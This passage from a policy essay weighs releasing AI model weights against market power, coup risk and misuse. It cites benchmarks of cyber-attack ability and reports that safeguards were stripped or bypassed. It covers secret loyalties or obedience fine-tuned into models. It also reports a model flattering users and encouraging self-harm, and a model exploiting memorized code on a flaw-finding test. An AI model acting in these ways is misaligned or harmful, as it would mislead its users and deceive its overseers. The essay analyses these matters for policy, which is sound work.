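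Secrets do not last forever, which reduces the waste from duplicated research. Researchers take what they know to new jobs, as Arrow noted, and an embargo ends on a fixed date. A six-month embargo may cause competitors to repeat only the work they do in those six months. Permanent secrecy is much harder to defend on these grounds, especially for failed experiments, because publishing them would save others money and give away little of the company's lead.

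### Commercial reasons presented as safety reasons

A company that keeps its research secret for profit can say that it is doing so for safety. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding GPT-4's details. Around the same time, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that if AI will eventually become "unbelievably potent", "it just does not make sense to open-source". Björkegren reports that other observers are suspicious because the industry became secretive just as its models became commercially valuable.

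Google said it had released generative AI slowly because the technology was dangerous. The US Justice Department, which was suing Google over its dominance in search, argued in court that the company had held back because it feared for its monopoly (Fortune, 2023). The department cited Google's quick launch of its own tools once Microsoft had entered the market.

Arrow's paper explains why a monopolist might delay. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from an old product, and a new one would earn $60 million but replace it. The company would gain only $10 million a year by launching the new product, while a newcomer would gain the full $60 million. Still, Google's sudden speed is also consistent with sincere caution, since a cautious company might abandon its caution when a competitor threatened its business.

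The terms of a restriction are often better evidence of its purpose than the stated reason. Google's 2023 rule let researchers publish only after the company had a chance to use their findings in its products, and DeepMind's embargo ended after six months. Those terms suit a commercial purpose, because a competitive advantage fades with time. Putting a dangerous method into a product would not normally make it safe. A restriction meant for safety should cover dangerous findings even when they have no commercial value, and exclude harmless ones that merely embarrass the company.

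A company can profit from withholding a model that really would be dangerous to release, so a commercial motive does not make a safety concern false. People still have to examine the danger itself.

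## Concentration of resources and power

People who say AI concentrates power may mean that a few companies hold most of the chips, data and skilled people that research requires. They may mean that a few sellers dominate the market and can dictate prices and terms. Or they may mean that a few people could gain coercive power, the ability to rule others whether or not they consent. One kind can exist without the others. A handful of companies that own nearly all the chips may still compete hard for customers, and a government could use AI to suppress its opponents after buying it from ten rival suppliers.

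Publishing a model affects computing resources, market power and coercive power differently. It doesn't give anyone more chips, but it spares others the cost of training. It lets more companies sell the same product, which should reduce each seller's market power. Its effect on coercive power is the hardest to predict, because a release reaches a government's opponents, its police and its foreign enemies at the same time.

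### Who holds the chips, data and people

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry also rose, from about a fifth in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020.

Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, counts a broader group of "notable" models. According to its 2025 edition, industry produced nearly 90% of those that appeared in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. The two counts cover different models, so they don't form a single trend, but universities have a small share in both.

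*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic-only teams had become rarer in the research that uses the most compute, especially on large general-purpose models. Academics increasingly worked with pretrained models that companies had published. Open weights therefore keep universities involved in the field, but they also let companies decide which models universities study.

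*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their access to chips. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their compute at three out of five or lower. Only about a tenth could use Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models. The sample is small and now two years old.

After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before. In 2023, a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national computing resource for AI researchers. At the planned rate, the four companies would spend that much in about 31 hours. Most of their money goes on serving customers rather than research, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between company researchers and academics.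 But unlike a university, a company that owns the machines can decide to use more of them for research.

Companies and academics can both download public text, but a company with a popular service also collects data on what people ask, where the model fails and how users correct it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that open-weight models scatter this information. If a thousand organisations run the same model on their own machines, each learns only from its own users, and nobody can combine what they learn. This is good for privacy, but it gives closed developers an advantage that publishing weights does not remove.

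Releasing a model's weights still lets anyone download the result of an expensive training run for free. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, training a model of that kind on as much text as Motif 3 was trained on would take about 5.4 million chip-hours and cost roughly $10 million, excluding failed runs and staff.

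### The argument that openness disperses power

Supporters of open weights use this to argue that publication spreads power more widely. Their argument has four premises:

1. A few companies control the most capable models.
2. People who depend on those models must accept the companies' prices, rules and decisions to withdraw them.
3. Publishing a model lets other people use, change and sell it without the developer's permission.
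4. Enough of those people have the means to do so.
5. Therefore publication reduces the companies' power over everyone else.

The first premise is true of the very best models, though open-weight models have often lagged them by only a few months. The second is true to the extent that customers have no alternative. The third depends on the licence, as Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 show. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

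*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July letter that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed, applies the argument to markets. It claims that open weights create competition among model developers, chip companies, cloud companies and businesses that build applications, and that this keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It also warns that a country that relies on a few closed models has a few points at which everything could fail. Some signatories sell chips and cloud computing and would profit from the policy they recommend, but economists can test their claim about competition.

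### What open-weight models do to prices

If a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable computers can sell access to the model, whereas otherwise only the developer and its chosen partners can. These companies all offer the same model, so they compete mainly on price and speed, and the price should fall towards the cost of running the computers.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares open and closed models using scores from two public rankings and price and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach many companies' models through one API. Weighted by use, open models cost about 84% less than closed ones, while closed models performed only about 10% better on important tests. Open models usually caught up within three to six months. Yet customers sent 80% of their tokens to closed models, which collected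 more than 95% of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved by switching from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better on the tests. For example, if a closed model scores 70 and costs $10 for a given amount of text, and an open one scores 72 and costs $2, switching would save $8 with no loss in test score. Across OpenRouter, they found possible savings of $104–146 million for 2025, or 57–80% of all spending there.

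OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, so the next step was a large extrapolation:

$$\text{possible savings}=\text{size of the market}\times\text{share of spending saved}$$

Nagle and Yue used three estimates of the market's size in 2025. The smallest, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, was $35.1 billion, and the largest, based on OpenAI's revenue, was $60.4 billion. Combining the lowest market estimate with the lowest share gives about $20 billion, and combining the highest of each gives about $48 billion. Their preferred figure is $24.8 billion, about 70% of the smallest market estimate.

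This figure doesn't measure money that customers wasted, because a test score may leave out things that matter to them, such as reliability, legal protection or trust in the supplier. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and treat the figure as the value customers seem to place on whatever the researchers couldn't observe. For example, Moonshot AI's own tests show Kimi K3 close to the best closed models, and ahead of them on some tasks, but the company concedes that K3 is still noticeably worse to use than the leading ones.

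The data also leave out most AI use, including chatbot subscriptions, which mostly pay for closed models, and models that people run on their own computers, which are open. These omissions bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows by how much.

Customers' habits may have changed since. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an undated post on an investor's blog, reports that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that he could classify as open or closed. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so they may be ahead of everyone else. A share of tokens is also not a share of money. If closed models have a share s of the tokens and cost r times as much, then

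$$\text{closed share of revenue}=\frac{rs}{rs+(1-s)}$$

In Nagle and Yue's figures, closed models process 80% of tokens at six times the price of open models. That gives closed models 96% of revenue, in line with the share Nagle and Yue observed. With Tunguz's figures and the same price ratio, closed models would still account for about 73% of revenue. At that ratio, open models would need about 86% of tokens to account for half.

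However, the ratio of six may be out of date. In November 2025, according to Nagle and Yue, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, then its leading model. Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for Kimi K3. K3 is a much stronger model than GPT-5, but the comparison shows that open weights do not guarantee a low price.

Competition among hosts had not lowered K3's price on the day Moonshot released the weights. Willison found seven companies offering the model through OpenRouter that day, most at exactly Moonshot's price. One day is too short to judge a market, but the licence may also have kept the price up, since large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, which could use it to take a share of their income. If the licence did have this effect, Moonshot has kept some of a closed developer's power over the price despite publishing the weights.

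Low prices also depend on someone continuing to fund new models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer, so developers must expect to gain later. If they stop expecting this, customers will keep the old weights but may not get new ones.

### What investors and users reveal

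Björkegren looked for the effects of open models in the market for US government bonds. He took 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed, and followed bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. A yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying a bond at its current price. Yields on long-term bonds fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one.

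Investors seem to have responded to the licence more than to the technology. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in their response based on a model's quality, how far it trailed the best model or, among open releases, whether its developer was Chinese. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems. Alternatively, open and closed developers may have happened to release their models at different moments in the bond market. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases was also hard to distinguish from the general trend.

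Share prices would be more direct evidence about concentration, because the leading companies' shares should fall around open releases if investors think open models weaken those companies. Björkegren saw signs of this among American technology firms closely associated with AI, particularly in 2023 and 2024, but considered the results too noisy to say much with confidence. His study justifies further research but is not yet evidence that openness disperses wealth.

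People who choose open models often care about control as well as price. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied a large Reddit community whose members run models on their own machines. They used software to sort more than 50,000 posts by topic, then closely read a sample of the most discussed ones. Members valued privacy, the freedom to experiment and protection from the risk that a company would change or withdraw its service. They also complained that the software was hard to learn and that closed models were better at some tasks, such as working in several languages.

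These are enthusiasts, so their reasons may not be typical. But their wish for a model that nobody can take away is relevant to market power. A customer who could switch to an open model has more bargaining power even if he never switches, because his supplier knows that he can. Usage figures like OpenRouter's do not capture this benefit.

### The objection from chips, clouds and tools

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that publishing models is not enough to disperse power, because a model is only one part of what someone needs to build and use AI, and a few companies control most of the other parts. They accept that the most open releases let people inspect, reuse and extend a system.

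The most obvious of these is compute. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, Nvidia dominates chip design and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. Someone who downloads a large model usually has to rent computers from a cloud company, which bought the chips from Nvidia, which had TSMC make them. *Public AI* (2025), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, similarly describes a small number of firms with influence over data and cloud platforms as well as models.

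Software matters too. Most AI developers use one of two free frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Facebook (now Meta) built PyTorch and Google built TensorFlow, as Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes. A company benefits when outsiders learn its framework, because it can easily adopt what they build and hire people who already know its tools. Widder, Whittaker and West add human labour to the list, since companies pay large numbers of people to label data and judge models' answers.

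Some argue that openness can even strengthen the large companies. Outsiders may improve a published model for free, and the developer can use their improvements in its own products. Free models can also increase demand for chips and cloud computing. Critics of openwashing complain that a company can call its models open to win regulatory exemptions meant for small developers and volunteers.

Users of open models depend on Nvidia's chips and on cloud providers, but so do users of closed models. Anyone who pays for Claude or GPT pays indirectly for Nvidia's chips, and must also accept the model developer's terms. Publishing the weights removes the user's dependence on the developer but not on the other companies. Openness therefore does not free anyone from Nvidia, but this alone does not show that it makes Nvidia more powerful.

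The stronger version of the objection needs evidence that open models increase total demand for the large companies' products, or help them in some other way. This is plausible for chips, and Nvidia clearly expects to benefit. Cloud companies could gain or lose. They can rent out machines to run open models, but customers who rely on open weights can switch clouds more easily than customers tied to one company's closed model. Open weights therefore probably shift power from model developers towards chip companies, and give ordinary customers somewhat more choice.

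Small models are an important exception. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on many laptops, so its users don't need a cloud company. The objection is strongest against the largest models, which are also the closest to the frontier.

### How many chips it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI stores most of them in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, for each number. The weights therefore occupy about

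$$2.8\times10^{12}\times0.5\text{ bytes}=1.4\times10^{12}\text{ bytes}$$

or 1.4 terabytes. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and 1,400 divided by 80 is 17.5, so a user needs at least eighteen such chips to hold the weights.

The real requirement is higher because, in this format, each group of 32 numbers also shares an extra byte that sets their scale, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, presumably because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely. Holding that much data takes twenty chips. The eight chips suggested in news reports would be enough only if each had at least 195 gigabytes of memory, as some newer chips do.

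Even that is not enough to use the model comfortably. A model needs working memory for the text it is reading and writing, and K3 can take in up to a million tokens at once. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them.

K3's design reduces the calculation the model needs, but not the memory. The model divides most of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Since the next token may need different experts, the machine must keep all of them in memory.

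| Way of using K3 | What it takes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights in memory | 20 chips with 80 GB each | $350,000 a year |
| Run it as Moonshot recommends | 64 chips | $1.1 million a year |
| Buy a billion tokens of output from Moonshot | An internet connection | $15,000 |

The first two costs assume a chip rents for $2 an hour all year. A university department that needs only a billion tokens would waste money by renting 64 chips, because the same money could buy about 75 billion tokens of output. It will normally use somebody else's copy of the model, so it still depends on a company with a data centre.

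This supports Widder, Whittaker and West on who can run a frontier model independently. The release still has some value to everyone else, because the department can choose among several hosts, and another host can go on offering K3 if Moonshot withdraws it. A hospital group or a medium-sized country could afford 64 chips, though neither could easily afford to develop K3. The number of organisations that can run such a model independently therefore grows from one to perhaps thousands, which is a large change but still leaves out most of the world's population.

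### Exclusive access and the danger of a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI systems to seize power illegally, including in an established democracy. The systems they consider would outperform the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. Leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials would be best placed to use them this way.

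*AI-enabled coups*, in the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. A president who orders soldiers to arrest the legislature needs soldiers who will obey and civil servants who will keep running the country the next day. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check, because the president would no longer need their cooperation.

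Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, lists three risk factors. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Somebody could give an AI system a secret loyalty to one person, which others would find hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires.

Publishing models would help most with the problem of exclusive access. If the legislature, the courts, the press and rival companies could all use a system as good as the president's, they could look for signs of a plot and defend their networks against attack. But the effect would be weaker than it first appears, for two reasons.

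In December 2026, the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed model it matched, counting only from the day the closed model went on sale. If a company had used its model privately for three months before that, it would have had the model for about six months before anyone could download an equal one, and that might be long enough for a group to carry out a coup.

Publishing a model gives everyone the same quality of system, but the number of copies each can run depends on how many chips they have. A company with 640,000 chips could run 10,000 installations of the size Moonshot recommends for K3, while a newspaper that rented 64 chips could run one. If power comes from having a vast AI workforce, whoever holds the most chips still has the advantage after a release. Concentration of compute could therefore concentrate coercive power, even if every developer published its weights.

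Release is less useful against the other two dangers and could make one of them worse. Outsiders can examine published weights for a secret loyalty, but with today's methods they might miss a well-hidden one. Having the training data as well would improve their chances. A loyal AI workforce might be easier to build with open weights. A closed developer can refuse to help an official who wants a model that obeys unlawful orders, but if the weights are public, he can have his own staff fine-tune the model to obey him, and no company can stop them.

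All of this is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist in the form Davidson and colleagues describe, and nobody has staged such a coup. Their argument about dependence on other people is still persuasive, because it requires only that an AI system follow instructions and be good enough to replace the people who might have refused, even if the system has no aims of its own.

### Release to everyone, or checks on the few

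A country that publishes powerful models to protect itself from its own leaders also gives those models to hostile states and criminal groups. How much this matters depends on what the models can do and what those states and groups could already do without them, which is the subject of the misuse argument. Even if the danger is small, more selective measures could avoid it. To prevent a monopoly of power, a society needs to give access to enough independent people, which it can do without giving access to everyone.

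Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that follow this approach, none of which requires a developer to publish weights. They want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army buys from three companies, for example, a conspirator who has corrupted one company's model still has to deal with the other two.

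Regulators can also deal with market power directly. A competition authority can block a merger, stop a cloud company from favouring its own model, or require a developer to serve rival businesses on equal terms. Governments can pay for public computing, which would reduce the concentration of research inputs in a way that publishing models cannot. Chatham House recommends both regulation in proportion to the risk and public investment in skills and AI systems, along with protection for open-source data. It also warns that restricting AI development to the most powerful corporations would be a major setback. Strict rules can do this unintentionally, because a company with thousands of lawyers can comply with requirements that would ruin a small competitor.

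Regulation's main weakness is that it relies on the government, and heads of state and military officials are among the people whom Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to stage a coup. A president who intends to seize power can dismiss or ignore the regulator and choose which "stakeholders" receive a shared system. But he cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the irreversibility of a release, usually the main argument against it, becomes an advantage here.

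People who trust courts and regulators to survive a political crisis will prefer controlled sharing, while those who expect these institutions to fail have more reason to accept the risks of release. Either way, copies of a model will protect people only if they have chips to run them on, and a government that controls a country's data centres could switch most of those chips off.

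## The misuse argument against releasing weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals and hostile governments can download them along with everyone else. People who oppose such releases reason as follows:

1. Some models can substantially help people who want to cause serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks or making biological weapons.
2. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them.
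3. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards (the measures meant to stop it from helping with harm), and the developer cannot see how people use it.
4. Defences will not improve fast enough to cancel out the help that attackers get.
5. Therefore developers should withhold the weights of these models.

The conclusion applies only to models that satisfy the first premise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this limit. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Hardly anyone disputes the second and third premises. People mostly disagree about which models are dangerous, how much a release adds to existing dangers, and whether defenders can keep up.

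### What a developer gives up

Some safeguards are part of the model, such as the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The developer can add others, such as monitoring and filtering, when people use the model through an API. Someone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave these out.

The refusals are harder to avoid because they are in the weights, but further training can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already made thousands of versions of text models that no longer refuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for such versions. Many of their makers want them for security testing, so the figure is weak evidence of criminal use. But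 some of the harm is well documented. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

A closed developer can also correct its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to use it.

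Irreversibility matters most when a developer is unsure whether a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is. Releasing it brings benefits worth 100, but if it is dangerous, it also causes harm worth 1,500. On average an immediate release loses 50:

$$100-0.1\times1500=-50$$

Now suppose the developer can find out whether the model is dangerous by waiting six months, which loses 20 of the benefits. Nine times out of ten the model will turn out to be safe, and the developer will release it and gain 80, so waiting is worth 72 on average.

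Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something from it, which is not guaranteed. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian parliament that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (cited in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

### Marginal risk

People can misuse almost anything, including chemistry textbooks and search engines. To judge a release, one has to ask what it adds to the dangers that exist without it. This addition is its marginal risk:

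$$\text{marginal risk}=\text{risk with the release}-\text{risk without it}$$

The second term includes whatever attackers could already do with books, the internet, closed models and any weights that other developers have published. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating the difference:

1. Identify the threat: who might use the model, for what, and against whom.
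2. Estimate the existing risk, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, compared with closed models and older technology.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. When they applied the steps to the automated search for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Models have become much better since then, so applying the same steps now may lead to a different conclusion.

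### The cyber case: an attack on a company's network

A criminal group that wants to break into a company's network and steal its data might know some programming but have no expert. It could download an open-weight model to find flaws and write the attack.

The existing risk is considerable. Criminals were breaking into companies' computer systems long before language models existed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies have found malicious groups, some linked to governments, using AI in their operations. Companies defend themselves with software updates that fix known flaws, programs that detect intruders, and staff who respond to break-ins.

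For the fourth step, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a useful comparison in July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper estimates the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

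| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in earlier tests of models released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulated network result weaker evidence because AISI has fewer networks than short tasks. The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals caused few problems, although DeepSeek's model occasionally declined a task, usually not for long.

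These figures exaggerate the danger in that the simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. But they also understate it, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, as a determined attacker would.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview could build complete attacks on software without human help, so Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched an open-weight model called GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's report on the model, concluded that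 it too had strong abilities of this kind. Z.ai and Irregular, a security research company, ran tests of their own:

| Who ran the test | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Full control over how a program runs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%; Kimi K3: 0% |
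| Z.ai | Finding known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Score for building attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Irregular | Attacks with several stages | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar but not identical test |

The gap of six attempts between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in the first row is so small that it could be due to chance. But Mythos Preview was Anthropic's model from April, and GLM-5.3 did much worse than the newer Mythos 5 at building attacks, even in tests by its own developer, Z.ai. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours while Mythos 5 completed 247, and that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results.

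The Chrome attacks in the first row also came from ExploitBench, so Z.ai's 54.4% looks inconsistent with Anthropic's 12%. Anthropic probably counted only complete attacks. The test also records how far a model gets through a series of milestones, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows in its results for Kimi K3.

The evidence on safeguards is less balanced. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of these techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques, so others might still work against Claude. Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the unaltered model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's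 models did, while the altered one refused only 6% of the time. The altered model could still do most of its ordinary work, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so readers have reason to be wary of its report. But others have reached similar conclusions. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Irregular said the same about its own tests, in which the model refused nothing.

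Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in public code. It drew on memorized code in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original code can spot a change without being good at finding flaws. Closed models also draw on memorized code. Memorization can't explain all of GLM-5.3's successes, though, because Anthropic's researchers used the model to find previously unknown flaws.

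Z.ai delayed the release by two weeks for more safety tests, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave access to selected security partners. Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment on Irregular's findings. Two weeks seems short by the standard of the risk framework that Z.ai employees later helped write. In it, Tse and colleagues advise developers who plan to release weights to act at lower levels of capability, because they will have no control after the release.

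The fifth step is about how easily companies can defend themselves. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, and developers can fix the flaws that are found, but every company that uses the software must then install the fixes. With a lag of four to seven months, a company that updates its systems once a year would still have many old flaws when attackers got the new abilities.

The remaining uncertainty is mostly about attackers. Nobody has shown how many real break-ins GLM-5.3 has caused. Running the full model takes a lot of compute, which Tse and colleagues expect will limit misuse of the largest models to well-resourced groups. However, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, with 20 minutes of human attention. A group without chips can also rent a model from a hosting company, although the host can then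 monitor how the group uses it.

On this evidence, GLM-5.3 probably added to the risk. It could do things that earlier open-weight models could not, and the closed models that were at least as capable had safeguards that resisted simple attacks. How much it added is unknown.

### The biological case: a novice in a laboratory

Another case is a person with little scientific training who wants to make a dangerous virus. Attacks of this kind have been very rare, but a successful one could kill far more people than a break-in at a company. Existing defences include controls on dangerous materials, companies that check orders for synthetic DNA, and health agencies that watch for outbreaks.

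OpenAI looked for evidence of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed that attackers would alter the model, so it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and tested it. One test covered the practical knowledge laboratory workers use to work out why an experiment failed. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

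OpenAI accepted that the release could add to the biological abilities available to the public. It went ahead because even the altered version stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety policy classed as high risk, and because other open-weight models were nearly as good.

A written test does not show whether a beginner could do the work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use language models and the internet and one that could use only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted harmless tasks that resembled the steps in producing a virus.

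The trial found no significant difference in its main outcome. About four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The researchers combined the results of the individual tasks and estimated that people with language models succeeded about 1.4 times as often, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made participants somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful.

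This is the best available evidence on what novices can do, and it counts against claims that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It does not settle what current models can do, because GLM-5.3 appeared a year after the trial and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. The trial also does not cover trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

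Some critics think this concern is misplaced. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, an article for the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, Frank argues that attackers are held back by the need for hands-on skill, a laboratory, equipment and materials, and by the need to avoid detection, rather than by a lack of text. He wants Congress to strengthen controls on these things and leave open models alone.

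Frank is right that a model can't supply a virus sample or an incubator. But attackers have to overcome every obstacle, so reducing one of them still makes success more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right information, a 10% chance of acquiring the skill and a 2% chance of getting the materials unnoticed. If the three are independent, then

$$0.5\times0.1\times0.02=0.001$$

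The attacker has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. A model that doubled his chance of acquiring the skill, by helping him correct his mistakes, would raise the total to two in a thousand. The chance would still be small, and the materials would still be the main obstacle. Whether the increase is acceptable depends on how many people try and how many could die. Stricter control of materials is a good idea with or without open models, because it would reduce the danger either way.

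Defence is also slower in biology than in computing. Amodei worries that capable models could soon help people turn widely available materials into pandemic viruses, while protecting a population would take years even if everything went well. The International AI Safety Report notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Once a model's weights are released, users can run it without such safeguards. Some open-weight models also have weaker safeguards from the start: CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models in its comparison.

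As of December 2026, therefore, the marginal risk is much less certain in biology than in cybersecurity, but the worst outcome is much worse. People who require evidence of harm before restricting a release will probably allow current models, but those who require evidence of safety will not, because no trial has provided it.

### The moving baseline

A test of marginal risk compares the risk after each release with the risk just before it. Each release in a long series can therefore pass the test by adding only a little risk, even if the releases together create a large danger.

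Suppose a policy allows any release that adds no more than two points of risk, and ten developers each release a model that adds one. Let R₀ be the risk before the first release and R₁₀ the risk after the tenth. Every release passes:

$$R_k-R_{k-1}=1\leq2\quad\text{for each release }k$$

But the total increase is

$$R_{10}-R_0=10$$

This is five times what the policy allows from any single release. Each developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, because earlier releases had already raised the baseline.

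OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that DeepSeek and Moonshot had already released models with similar biological abilities. Without those earlier releases, gpt-oss would have added more to what was already available. The next developer can make the same argument, with gpt-oss as one of the existing models.

A faster example comes from the summer of 2026. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Kimi K3 beat it at building attacks in July, and GLM-5.3 took the lead in August. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with Kimi K3 leaves out K3's progress over GLM-5.2 a few weeks earlier. GLM-5.3's gain over Kimi K3 was large by itself, since neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 had managed any of the tasks in Anthropic's test of full control over a program. A marginal-risk test can still catch a sudden jump like this, but it tends to miss gradual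 progress.

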